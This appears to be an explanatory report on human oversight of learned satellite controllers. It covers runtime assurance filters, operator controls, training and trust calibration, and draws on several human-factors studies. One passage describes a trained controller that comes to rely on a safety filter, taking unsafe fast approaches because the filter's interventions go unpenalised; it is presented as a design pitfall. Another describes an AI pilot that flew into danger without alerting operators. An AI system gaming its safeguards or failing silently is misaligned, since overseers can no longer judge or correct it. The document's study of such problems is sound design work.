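Let α be 0.01 per second, and let the network request 0.8 metres a second throughout. For comparison, the switching system in the table looks 60 seconds ahead, and its backup stops the approach.

| Distance from target | Fastest speed the filter allows | Filter's command | Switching system's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 90 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0 |
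| 60 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0 |
| 50 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 90 metres, the filter halves the speed and lets the inspection continue, while the switching system stops the satellite because 60 seconds at the requested speed would bring it to 42 metres. A real filter controls thrust rather than speed, so it also has to leave room to brake.

The filter interferes less, but it needs a formula for each limit. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the STARS team used a filter for most limits and a switch for those that did not fit the mathematics, such as total fuel use. The filter also needs access to the right level of control. The network in the 2026 flight chose directions, and an existing control system turned the spacecraft towards them. A safeguard at the network's level can't directly enforce limits on torque or speed, and it tends to intervene unnecessarily.

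The operator's next step after an intervention depends on the backup. Some backups only make the satellite safe, for example by turning its solar panels to the Sun and contacting the ground. The operator then has to decide how to resume the mission. Others, such as a simpler controller that engineers already trust, can finish the task. An alert should therefore show which backup is running and whether the inspection is continuing.

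Either method can fail if the information it uses is wrong. If the distance sensor reads 90 metres when the true distance is 60, the filter in the example will allow four times the proper speed.

### How a safeguard can hide a weak controller

When a satellite never breaks a safety limit, an operator who sees only its path can't tell whether it has a good controller or a poor one that the filter keeps correcting. Suppose two learned controllers each complete 100 approaches without a violation, but the filter intervenes 60 times with the second and never with the first. If the filter fails to correct one unsafe command in every 200, the second controller will cause a violation about once in 330 approaches.

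Training can produce such a controller, as when the STARS networks came to depend on a filter whose interventions carried no penalty. To see why, suppose a network earns 100 points for finishing an inspection and loses one point for each minute it takes. A careful approach takes 30 minutes and earns 70 points. A fast approach takes 20 minutes and earns 80, but only because the filter steps in 15 times to prevent a collision. Training will favour the fast approach. If each intervention also loses the network a point, the fast approach earns only 65, and training will favour the careful one.

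The filter can still be worth using in training. Hobbs and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that guardrails can speed up learning by keeping the network's trial and error within safe states. In later tests, a filter can correct an unsafe command so that engineers don't have to stop the test.

The team should also test the network in simulation with the filter off. Tests with the filter on measure the network and filter together, at particular limits. Their results may no longer apply if someone changes a limit or if a sensor that the filter needs fails.

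The STARS interface includes a mock-up of a timeline that shows when and why the filter intervened, such as to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. An operator could use it to understand a single intervention, but also needs to see how often interventions happen. If the filter used to intervene on one approach in 50 and now intervenes on one in five, something has changed, even though every approach has ended safely. An alert about the rate should prompt an investigation before anyone blames the controller, because a faulty sensor or an overly strict limit could also make interventions more frequent.

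### An AI pilot whose protection failed silently

A simulator experiment from 2024 tested how runtime assurance affects the people it protects. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, analysed data from 27 people who identified ships from a simulated aircraft cabin while an AI pilot flew. Twenty-two of them had no flying experience. Hostile ships damaged the aircraft if it came within their range. Each participant worked with four versions of the AI pilot:

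- one flew a search pattern and immediately followed the participant's changes
- one could refuse the changes and gave no reason
- one steered around hostile ships using a smallest-change filter
- one could suggest a better search pattern for the participant to accept or reject

Participants used each version with ten slow ships and again with 20 faster ones. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, compares the basic version with the filtered one, apparently using data from the same experiment. When there were many ships, the filter reduced damage but made missions longer. It also made results more consistent. On a combined score for damage and time from 0 to 1, the middle half of results covered a range of 0.057 with the filter and 0.163 without it.

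That range leaves out the filter's worst failures. In a few crowded scenarios, no command satisfied every constraint. The AI pilot then flew on into range of hostile ships without warning anyone, and participants who did not reroute it took damage. The researchers plot five unusually high damage scores that they attribute to these failures, and leave another five extreme scores off the plot. Those runs should matter more than the middle half to someone choosing a safety system.

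Participants may also have known less about what was happening when the filter was on. After the scenarios with many ships, 44.4% answered a question about the situation correctly with the filter, compared with 70.3% with the basic version. But participants using the filter were asked which quarter of the search area was emptiest, which may have been harder than the question for the basic version, how many red ships had appeared. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control screen about as much in both versions, so they had not obviously stopped paying attention.

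The evidence on trust comes mainly from interviews. Participants said the filter's protection made them trust the AI pilot more, though the statistical results did not strongly support this. Those who experienced a failure said their trust fell. Most participants said that in real life they would trust the AI pilot with general navigation but not with precise flying near hostile ships. This matches where the filter failed, but the researchers did not measure trust after each scenario, so they can't show how it changed.

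The AI pilot could easily have warned the participant instead of failing silently, because optimisation software normally reports when it has found no solution. It could also have switched to a backup, such as turning away from the nearest ship. A satellite's filter should do both, because an operator who has learned to rely on it needs to know at once when it stops working.

The filter should also give a reason when it changes an operator's command. The version that refused requests without explanation frustrated participants most. An operator who doesn't know why the filter blocked her script may waste time sending it again, or turn off a limit that was protecting the spacecraft.

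### Telling people about the limits in advance

A team can also tell operators about a controller's weaknesses before they start using it. Ventura and colleagues tested this with members of the public in their skin-lesion experiment. Before judging the AI system's predictions, each participant received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three showed examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth showed both and warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

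The warning affected people's ratings of individual predictions but not their general trust in the system. Only some measures showed a change in the gap between those ratings and the system's real performance. Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warning made people better judges of the system. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions also made little difference.

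 Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warning made people better judges of the system.

The predictions that people saw seemed to affect their trust only slightly more than the introductions did. The researchers divided the cases into five sets and gave each participant one set. The choice of set accounted for about 6% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introductions accounted for another 5%. The difference was much larger when the researchers measured how far people's ratings of individual predictions were from the system's performance. On average, the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in that gap and the introductions for about another 3%. This comparison overstates the advantage of experience over instruction because most of the performance measures were calculated separately for each set, so the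 gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given every prediction the same rating.

The warning was also hard to use. Participants learned that small distortions could change a prediction, but they could not easily tell whether an image was distorted. A satellite operator would have the same difficulty with a warning that the network "may perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions". A statement such as "engineers trained this network on targets that rotate at up to 5 degrees a second" would be more useful, if her display shows the target's rotation rate and alerts her when it exceeds that limit.

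## Let the operator set bounds and redirect the system

An operator who doubts part of what a controller is doing needs a way to respond without switching it off. Directability, the ability to shape what a system does while it runs, gives her one. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) treats directability as one of three requirements for people and robots that work together. The other two are observability, meaning each side can see the other's status, and predictability, meaning each can anticipate the other's actions. Confidence displays, explanations and warnings help with those two, but they don't give the operator a new way to act.

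### Acting on partial trust

If an operator can only leave a controller on or switch it off, most differences in how much she trusts it don't change her choice. For example, if her scripted commands succeed 60% of the time, she should leave the controller on whether she thinks it has a 65% or a 95% chance of success.

Suppose the network has an 8% chance of failing on a close approach. As in the earlier examples, a failure means a loss of 20, while taking over means a loss of 1 and always works. Leaving the network on gives an average loss of 1.6, so taking over is better. If the operator can also raise the minimum distance from the target from 50 metres to 150, she has a third option. A failure at that distance means a loss of only 5, because it ruins the inspection without risking a collision. The poorer pictures add a loss of 0.3 whether or not the network fails. The average loss is then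 0.7, which is lower than for either of the other options.

Leaving the network in control at a safer distance also lets the operator keep watching how it performs, which she could not do if she took over.

### Five ways to direct a controller

The main forms of direction run roughly from weak to strong:

| What the operator does | Example | What the network still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among plans | Picks the slowest of three predicted paths | Every command along the way |
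| Weights goals | Makes fuel count twice as much as time | Which path to take |
| Sets limits | Raises the minimum distance | Everything inside the limits |
| Changes the task | Asks for another look at panel 7 | How to get there |
| Takes over | Sends scripted commands | Nothing |

The order isn't strict, since a very tight limit can restrict the network more than a new task does. The forms also do different jobs. A limit can keep the satellite away from something but can't make it inspect panel 7, and a choice among plans is useless if all the plans are bad.

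Operators also need a way to pause an inspection. The STARS team developed runtime assurance for steering a satellite into a closed elliptical path around its target, where it can stay without using fuel or hitting the target. An operator could use such a path to give herself time to think without having to fly the satellite.

### The STARS interface

The STARS prototype gives operators control mainly through the runtime assurance filter, because the team found more to adjust there than in the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues' 2025 paper shows the screens as mock-ups. The team developed the design with its engineers and members of the US Space Force.

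In the settings window, each constraint is a tile. The operator can rank the tiles by dragging them or typing in a rank, and she can set values and turn constraints on or off. An information icon opens a help card that explains how the filter enforces the constraint, with a picture of the quantities she is setting. She can also open a larger view that shows the constraint on a drawing of the spacecraft. For power, she can type in the minimum or drag it on the drawing.

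The operator can also state a preference, such as saving time or fuel. The interface then presents several courses of action with their predicted paths. Each comes from a different algorithm, trained with different priorities and starting positions. She can pick one or substitute her own. During the mission, she also has the scripted override and the timeline of the filter's interventions.

The predicted paths make the options easy to compare, but the operator also needs each network's test results. A fuel-saving network, for example, might have the most attractive predicted path but the fewest hardware tests.

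### Why the operator can't reweight goals in flight

The STARS interface offers a choice of pre-trained networks because the method for reweighting goals during a mission was not yet mature. Reinforcement learning normally fixes the balance between goals in training. For an inspection, the balance might look like this:

score = points inspected − w × fuel used

The weight w sets how much fuel use matters. The team studied a method that trains a network over a range of weights, so that an operator can choose the weight after training. In simulation, the resulting networks behaved in line with the chosen weights. They also used significantly less fuel than the baseline networks while still performing the inspection well.

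Even a mature version could confuse operators. Suppose a fast path inspects 95 points and uses 20 units of fuel, while a slow path inspects 85 and uses 8. The fast path scores higher until w reaches about 0.83. An operator who moves the slider for w from 0.1 to 0.8 sees no change, but at 0.9 the satellite switches to the slow path.

Testing would be harder too. Each weighting is in effect a different controller, so good performance at one setting is weak evidence of good performance at another. A choice of three pre-trained networks gives the operator coarser control, but engineers can test all three.

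A controller could also infer what the operator wants. Hobbs and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people played a game with AI partners. Partners that recognised the person's role and adapted to it did better than those with a fixed or random role. The STARS team preferred to let the operator make the adjustments. That suits a spacecraft, because a controller that keeps adapting is harder to predict and its test results go out of date.

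### No published operator tests so far

The 2025 paper left tests with operators to later work, and none appear to have been published as of October 2026. In the 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues say such tests should examine how people set limits on the autonomy, how well they understand the situation, how hard they have to work, and how control passes between them and the system. They recommend testing early, while the results can still change the design, but report no results from operators.

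In a doctoral thesis, *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training*, Buchner (2025) ran an experiment in which people supervised a spacecraft and could intervene. They performed better with a three-dimensional view of the spacecraft than with traditional displays, and virtual reality gave no further benefit over a screen. This indirectly supports drawing predicted paths, as STARS does, but it doesn't show whether operators can rank constraints sensibly.

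### A change that locks the operator out

Ranking constraints looks harmless because the order has no effect until two of them conflict. Suppose an operator wants to save fuel for a second inspection. She sets the fuel limit so that the satellite can use only 20 more grams, and ranks it above the communication constraint, which makes the satellite turn its antenna towards the ground station at set times. The reaction wheels are close to their top speed, so the satellite can turn only if it fires its thrusters to slow them, which takes 30 grams. (The numbers are invented.)

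Nothing happens until 14:10, when the satellite should turn towards the station but can't do so within the fuel limit. Fuel ranks higher, so the satellite doesn't turn, and the operator loses contact. She can no longer send a command to restore the old ranking. Total fuel use never falls, so the next contact will fail for the same reason. Her ranking has saved 30 grams of fuel, but she may have lost the satellite unless it has another antenna or a rule that overrides the ranking.

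An interface that showed only two tiles changing places would hide all of this. Before accepting the change, the ground software should simulate it and show her:

- when the two constraints first conflict, and which one gives way
- how much fuel she saves
- how long she will be out of contact, and whether she can still reverse the change
- whether engineers have tested the network under the new limits

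It could also suggest a cheaper way to save the fuel, such as skipping one panel.

The example also shows that a ranking can't specify how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. If fuel ranks above communication, saving a single gram of fuel takes priority over a whole contact. An operator who thinks fuel matters only slightly more than usual can't express that by moving a tile.

Some limits should therefore stay locked. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) distinguish hard constraints, which a spacecraft must never violate, from soft ones, which it may violate when it has no alternative. Operators should rank only the soft ones. A team should lock any limit whose violation would do permanent damage or stop the operator from correcting a mistake. For the inspection satellite, these include the minimum distance from the target, the angle between sensitive instruments and the Sun, the lowest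 battery charge, and a reserve of fuel for contacting the ground. The preferred speed and any distance beyond the minimum can stay adjustable.

The same constraint may need both treatments. For example, missing one contact might be acceptable, but missing three in a row might not be. The STARS mock-ups let operators turn constraints off, so a team that builds on them has to decide which limits to lock.

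### DART, a spacecraft that took no commands

In April 2005, NASA launched DART to show that a pre-programmed spacecraft could meet another satellite, MUBLCOM, without help. When DART went wrong, ground staff could watch but had no way to direct it. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the designers gave DART no ability to receive commands from the ground, which they considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

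Ground staff noticed irregularities in DART's navigation before it began its close manoeuvres. When it left its waiting orbit to approach MUBLCOM, they saw that it was using far more fuel than expected. They realised it would probably have to end the mission early, but they could do nothing about it. DART hit MUBLCOM less than 11 hours into a mission planned for 24. Both spacecraft survived, but DART met none of its 14 requirements for close operations.

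The collision began when one of DART's GPS receivers gave a velocity that was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. The navigation software kept resetting itself with that value, about once every three minutes. DART then missed a waypoint 200 metres behind MUBLCOM by less than 2 metres. Reaching it would have switched on accurate distance measurements, and without them DART could steer towards MUBLCOM but not tell how far away it was. When they collided, DART was closing at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

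A command to stop and back away could well have prevented DART's collision with MUBLCOM. Ground staff had reasons to send one, and DART spent up to three hours on close manoeuvres before the impact. Finer control might not have helped. Nobody on the ground knew about the collision at the time, so an operator could hardly have steered DART around MUBLCOM at the last minute. The fuel figures were also misleading, because about 30% of the fuel was left when DART's readings showed a nearly empty tank.

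The root causes NASA lists include poor navigation design, inadequate testing and weak management. The missing command link is not on the list, and a command link would have fixed none of these problems. Limits would not have been enough either, because DART's collision-avoidance system, which activated 83 seconds before the impact, relied on the same faulty navigation data. NASA recommended that future spacecraft of this kind detect collisions with sensors independent of their main navigation. If an operator sets a minimum distance, the spacecraft needs independent sensors to enforce it too, or the limit may fail along with the controller.

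### Dispatchers, sliders and plays

The best evidence on giving people this kind of control comes from a small NASA study, *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2018). Four dispatchers and two airline pilots monitored up to 30 simulated aircraft from the ground. When an aircraft had to divert, for example because of a sick passenger or bad weather, a planning tool ranked the available airports.

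Participants started the tool by calling one of 13 plays, which were preset responses to types of event. The idea comes from sports playbooks, and Miller and Parasuraman developed it in 2007 as a way for people to delegate to automation. The medical emergency play gave extra weight to nearby hospitals and arrival time. In one example, the tool recommended Cheyenne, with a trauma centre 3 nautical miles from the airport, over Denver, which was closer to the aircraft but further from a trauma centre.

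After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios. In one, the station had extra "teaming" features: an electronic checklist that divided the work between the person and the automation, a table of the factors behind each recommendation, and sliders for changing the weights. In the other, participants had the plays and recommendations but used a paper checklist.

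All six preferred the station with the extra features. They were also more confident in the diversions they chose, at 7.8 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.3 without them. They were not significantly more likely to find the tool's recommendations acceptable or to rely on them without hesitation, but with six people, only a large difference would have shown up.

Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, report what the participants did. They took longer over each diversion with the extra features, and most of the added time went on the planning tool:

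| Average seconds per diversion | With the features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the planning tool | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 | 20.7 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| Total | 101.2 | 63.7 |

People used the sliders selectively. Five of the six changed the weight on distance when a fire broke out in an aircraft's lavatory, presumably because they wanted the nearest runway. Only one changed the weights for the medical emergency, which suggests that the preset weights for that play already suited most of them.

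These results don't show that control itself helped. Participants got the sliders together with the table and the checklist, and may have liked the information more than the ability to change anything. When they didn't move the sliders, they still spent 41.9 seconds on the planning tool, so a little over half of the extra looking time there occurred without any adjustment. This comparison is rough because participants chose when to use the sliders and may have used them on harder cases.

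The two accounts also differ on what participants saw in the condition without the features. Brandt and colleagues write that the map explained the recommendation in both conditions, while Strybel and colleagues describe a map with only a weather report. If the second account is right, the conditions differed even more in the information they gave participants. Both conditions included plays, so the study can't show whether plays are better than some other way of delegating.

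A satellite team could separate the effects by testing four versions of its display: the factors and the sliders together, the factors alone, the sliders alone, and neither. If operators do as well with the factors alone as with both, they are benefiting from the information and the team can leave out the sliders.

Plays also make a learned controller easier to test. If an operator can choose one of five networks and switch each of 14 constraints on or off, there are 81,920 combinations, before she changes any values. A team can't test all of those, but it can test six plays, such as "inspect slowly", "retreat" and "hold in a safe orbit", each with its own network and limits. The operator could then look up how often each play succeeds.

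### What direction costs

Giving operators more control takes more of their time. In the dispatcher study, the extra features added about 37 seconds to each diversion, although participants rated their workload as lower. That is little extra time with a handful of diversions in 50 minutes, but it could matter to someone who supervises a dozen satellites or has one minute before a close approach.

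A controller can reduce this load by asking for direction only when it needs it. Johnson and colleagues describe a system by Fong in which a robot asks its operator questions, such as whether it can drive through an obstacle. If the operator doesn't answer in time, the robot decides for itself. For a satellite near its target, the safer default would be to hold or retreat. Johnson and colleagues also advise designers to provide only as much directability as the task needs, which is sensible because every added setting is one more thing to understand and test.

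The operator can also make things worse, as she could have on the Sun-avoidance flight by turning the satellite back towards its assigned direction. The team can use the earlier comparison between the network and the scripts to judge a whole record of overrides. If the scripts work 60% of the time, her overrides break even when 40% of the manoeuvres they replaced would have failed, and that figure drops to 5% if the scripts work 95% of the time. The team can estimate what share would have failed by rerunning the overridden manoeuvres in a simulator.

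Automatic protection sometimes works better than giving the operator more to do. It did in Agbeyibor and colleagues' patrol aircraft simulation, but most of the participants were inexperienced, and trained operators might have steered better.

The filter can also protect a satellite from its operator's mistakes, because it can check commands from any source. Passing scripted commands through it would stop a mistyped number from sending the satellite into its target. But the operator needs a way to bypass the filter if its distance reading is faulty. Requiring a second person to approve the bypass would add a delay, which is reasonable for a rare action but could be too long in an emergency.

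Control may also make operators feel safer than they are. The dispatchers were more confident in their choices with the sliders and the table, but neither account of the study shows that they chose better airports. Their confidence may have been justified, or it may have come partly from having something to adjust. Participants in Desai and colleagues' robot experiments likewise tied their trust more to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

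A satellite team can guard against this by showing what each adjustment does. If an operator selects the fuel-saving network and the predicted path doesn't change, the display should show that the selection has no effect on this pass. Operator trials should also compare the outcome of each adjustment with what would have happened without it, since an operator who makes many changes may look engaged while achieving very little.

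## Train operators and correct their trust after failures

Good displays and controls only help an operator who knows when to use them. Training can show her where the controller performs badly before she encounters a failure in flight. After a failure, the team has to help her judge correctly whether to trust the controller less in all conditions, less in one condition, or as much as before.

### What operators should practise

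Training should start from the table of results by condition. Trainers can describe an upcoming pass, ask the trainee to find its row and say whether the network or the scripts should fly it, and then run the pass in a simulator. Trainees also need to learn which rows have no results.

Simulated failures, such as a reaction wheel that starts late or a filter that intervenes more often than usual, should look as they would in orbit. Some sessions should include harmless events that resemble failures, such as the satellite turning away from its target because the Sun is near. Otherwise, operators may learn to treat every odd movement as a failure. As in an operator trial, some sessions should contain no failures, and trainers should state the real failure rate.

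Practicing takeovers keeps the operator's skills fresh and lets the team estimate P_man, the chance that her scripted commands work. If six of ten practice takeovers succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%, so the team should pool results from many sessions before it enters a figure in the table. Trainers should start some takeovers without warning while she is busy with another task, and record how long she takes to send the first command.

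She also needs feedback on her own interventions. After a session, trainers can rerun each manoeuvre she interrupted, this time leaving the network on. Suppose she intervened 20 times and 12 of those manoeuvres would have gone well. She would learn that she often interrupts good manoeuvres. If nine of the 12 came while the satellite was avoiding the Sun, she would also learn which behaviour she is misreading.

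Trainers should judge an operator's choices by what she could have known when she made them. Leaving the network on was right under conditions where it succeeds 98% of the time, even on the pass where it failed. If trainers mark that choice as a mistake, they will teach her to react to bad luck.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

A briefing can cover failures that are too rare or dangerous to stage. But people can find general warnings hard to use, as the skin-lesion experiment showed, and they can also learn surprisingly little from experience.

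de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe an experiment in which people supervised four drones that identified targets. For some participants, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Participants could check an image before accepting a drone's answer. Those who received information about the drones' performance trusted the faulty one much less than the others and checked it more. Those without that information did not significantly distinguish it from the others, in either their trust or their checking.

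As a side effect of the information, participants who knew about the faulty drone trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than informed participants whose four drones were all perfect. Distrust doesn't always spread this way, since operators of the simulated plant described earlier kept trusting the controllers that worked independently. A briefing about the network's weakness in bad light should therefore also state which parts of the satellite that weakness doesn't affect, such as the safety filter.

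de Visser and colleagues report that people checked the drones best when they had both performance feedback and training with scenarios. A satellite team has good reason to use both too.

### Thirty drone crews and three kinds of training

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, *Human Factors*, 2021) compared three kinds of training in 30 teams of three. Each team flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Two participants worked as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script.

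All teams had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. The three versions differed as follows:

- ordinary training covered the task and the controls
- coordination training added a pilot who modelled good communication, by sending information sooner and asking for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60
- calibration training added a warning that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and a staged delay after which participants had to send a message again

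The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in each mission after the first. Some failures affected the equipment, such as screens that lost power, and others affected the pilot, which misunderstood messages in two missions. In the last mission, a simulated hijacking sent the drone towards an enemy waypoint while the pilot's messages described a normal course.

| Outcome, compared with ordinary training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
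|---|---|---|
| Pilot failures that teams overcame | More | No significant improvement |
| Equipment failures that teams overcame | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better | No significant difference |
| Information offered for each request | More | No significant difference |
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission (one question) | No significant difference | Higher |
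| Trust in the pilot (eight questions) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Coordination training improved performance during the pilot's failures, although the researchers had expected it to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's. The study had ten teams in each group and three pilot failures per team, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The benefit may also fade. Johnson, Demir and colleagues found in *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* that teams with coordination training sent more information at first, but the difference appeared to shrink over time.

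It is also doubtful that the calibration training calibrated anyone's trust. Teams that received it kept about the same level of trust from the first mission to the last, while the other teams ended with lower trust. But the last rating came right after the mission in which the pilot's messages were false, when lower trust might well have been more accurate. The researchers did not compare trust with the pilot's actual reliability.

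Better calibration could hardly have changed what the teams did, because only the pilot could fly the drone and they could only keep sending it messages or give up. An operator with scripted commands has an alternative, so calibration training might help her more. The study also can't separate the effects of the warning and the staged delay, because the same teams received both. A satellite team could separate them by giving four groups the warning, a staged failure, both or neither.

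### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Researchers who study trust repair usually look at what a machine can do or say after a failure to raise a person's trust again. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes four common strategies and how researchers think each one works. The messages here are invented:

| Strategy | Example | How it is thought to work |
|---|---|---|
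| Apology | "Sorry, the inspection missed panel 7." | The person forgives the failure |
| Explanation | "A reaction wheel started 20 seconds late." | The person learns why it happened |
| Promise | "The next inspection will include panel 7." | The person thinks about the future instead of the past |
| Denial | "The controller worked. The ground station sent the wrong target." | The person blames something else, often because of false information |

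Of these four, only an explanation is meant to work by teaching the operator something about the system. (A statement that the ground station caused the failure is also useful if it is true, but then it is an explanation.)

The average benefit of trust repair is small. A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and found a statistically significant overall effect, but Esterwood called it too small to be "practically meaningful" (reported in Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best.

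The results behind the average are also inconsistent. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) listed three earlier studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. This may be partly because people respond differently. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), people with a strong general tendency to trust were more receptive to apologies. Denial also caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation did.

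Repeated failures further weaken the effect of attempts to repair trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews studies in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped restoring people's belief in a robot's ability as its failures accumulated. Trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than when it failed after a simpler repair. Denying a failure sometimes left trust lower than attempting no repair.

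Explanations also seem to repair trust better after errors than after deliberate trade-offs. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner led participants into a hazard and then gave one of two explanations. Saying it had failed to detect the threat repaired every aspect of trust the researchers measured, while saying it had knowingly taken a risky route to save time repaired only participants' view of its ability. An operator may likewise accept that a sensor failed but still object if the network's training favoured speed over safety. Explaining the trade-off again is unlikely to satisfy her, and she may be right to want different priorities.

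Seeing a system correct its mistake gives an operator better evidence than a message does. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology improved how people felt about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. Pessimistic participants gave more weight to seeing the robot correct its mistake. The researchers recommend corrective action, evidence that people can check, and an automatic switch to human confirmation after errors.

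For the satellite, engineers could repeat the failed pass in the simulator with the old and new controllers, then show the operator both results. They should also vary the lighting and the target's rotation to check that the fix works beyond the original case. If the fault was in a wheel, she needs to see a hardware test too.

### Making trust accurate after a failure

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines repair as an act intended to enhance trust after a system has damaged it. That definition doesn't require the system to deserve more trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which more people followed a robot out of a building when it gave its repair message during a simulated emergency rather than straight after its earlier mistake. The better-timed message helps people if the robot can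 now find the way out, but otherwise it puts more of them in danger.

Suppose the satellite's network succeeds on 98% of passes with slowly rotating targets and 50% with fast ones, and that four targets in five are slow. The scripts succeed 60% of the time with either. An operator who trusts the network 90% in both conditions sees it fail on a fast target. Her trust could change in several ways (the figures are invented):

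| | Trust with slow targets | Trust with fast targets | What she does | Passes that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 90% | 90% | Leaves the network on | 88% |
| After the failure, with no help | 50% | 50% | Always takes over | 60% |
| After a successful apology | 90% | 90% | Leaves the network on | 88% |
| After learning the cause | 98% | 50% | Takes over for fast targets | 90% |

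The apology is much better than leaving her to distrust the network everywhere, but it also leads her to repeat the mistake she made before the failure. Learning the cause raises her trust in one condition and lowers it in the other. The gain of two percentage points would matter more if a failure with a fast target could cause a collision.

Lowering trust is the right correction whenever an operator expects more of the system than the evidence supports. This can happen before any failure, for example when new tests reveal a weakness or a mission enters a situation whose row in the table is blank. de Visser and colleagues call lowering trust "dampening" and contrast it with "repair", which raises trust that is too low.

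Some failures should barely change her trust. In the earlier table, the network had succeeded in all ten hardware tests in good light with a slow target. If the next pass under those conditions fails and the team counts it as an eleventh test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 26% to 36%. The lowest plausible success rate is then 64%, still above the scripts' success rate of 60%, so she should leave the network on. This assumes that the satellite hasn't changed. If the failed pass was the first sign of a worn wheel, the ten earlier successes are weak evidence about the next pass.

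### Prompts that respond to what the operator does

The ground software could also prompt the operator when it detects signs of misplaced trust. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested such a system with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose whether to use the drone's automatic inspection or check the image themselves.

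The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The screen always showed its current reliability, and participants knew that manual inspection was right 75% of the time on average. The software inferred overtrust from participants' choices because it couldn't observe their trust. It prompted participants who chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more reliable, if they had done the same on at least one of the two previous checkpoints.

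Participants received no prompt or one of four kinds: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone face, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea." The researchers recruited 194 people and analysed the 116 who completed at least 15 checkpoints in time. The results for bad weather were:

| Prompt | Checkpoints inspected by hand | Sensitivity, d′ | Correct inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
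| None | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Words | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon face | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

All four prompted groups inspected by hand significantly more often when the weather turned bad, while the group without prompts did not. People given the written prompt also distinguished potholes from intact road significantly better than the unprompted group. The differences in the share of correct inspections were not statistically significant.

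That share is still about what the change in behaviour would predict. People were right on roughly 86% of manual inspections in bad weather. If they do 63% of the inspections with that accuracy and leave the rest to a drone that is right half the time, about 73% should be correct. If they do 22% by hand, the figure is 58%. The experiment may have been too small to confirm the difference.

The constant reliability indicator had little effect by itself. Pilots in the icing experiment did perform better with continually updated confidence information, but they were experienced instructors, while the drone participants were members of the public who had a few minutes to learn what the indicator meant.

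It is less clear whether the prompts corrected anyone's trust. Okamura and Yamada recorded choices and did not ask people how reliable they thought the drone was. Someone could follow the written advice without learning how the weather affected the drone. A better test would be to remove the prompts later and check whether people still switched to manual inspection in fog. Another problem is that the analysis excluded 78 people, 40% of those recruited, because they flew the drone off course and ran out of time.

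This experiment covered only overtrust. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) extended the work to undertrust.

When a satellite operator on the loop lets the network continue, she makes no choice that the software can observe, so the software would have to compare each pass with the table. If the network is about to fly a pass under conditions where the scripts do better, the software could display: "Bad light, slow target. The network succeeds on 21% of simulated passes like this, and the scripts on 60%." It could also display the figures if she keeps taking over where the network clearly does better. It shouldn't recommend either controller for conditions whose row is blank. A risk of collision would justify prompting her before the first bad choice rather than after the second.

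An operator may also have good reasons to choose the less reliable option. She might leave the network on for an unimportant pass because another satellite needs her attention. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a factor that reflects how willing a person is to do the task by hand. It would be simpler for a satellite team to let the operator dismiss the prompt and record why.

### Enough trust for the task

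Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue for "satisficing" trust, which means keeping it good enough for the task at hand, rather than mainly repairing it after each failure. A team can do this by raising trust or by lowering the amount of trust the task requires.

The earlier example of a close approach illustrates the second option. At 50 metres from the target, leaving the network on makes sense only if its chance of success is above 95%. At 150 metres, where a failure does less damage, a chance above 86% is enough. An operator who puts that chance at 90% can move the satellite out to 150 metres and use the network there, without needing an apology or a reassuring message.

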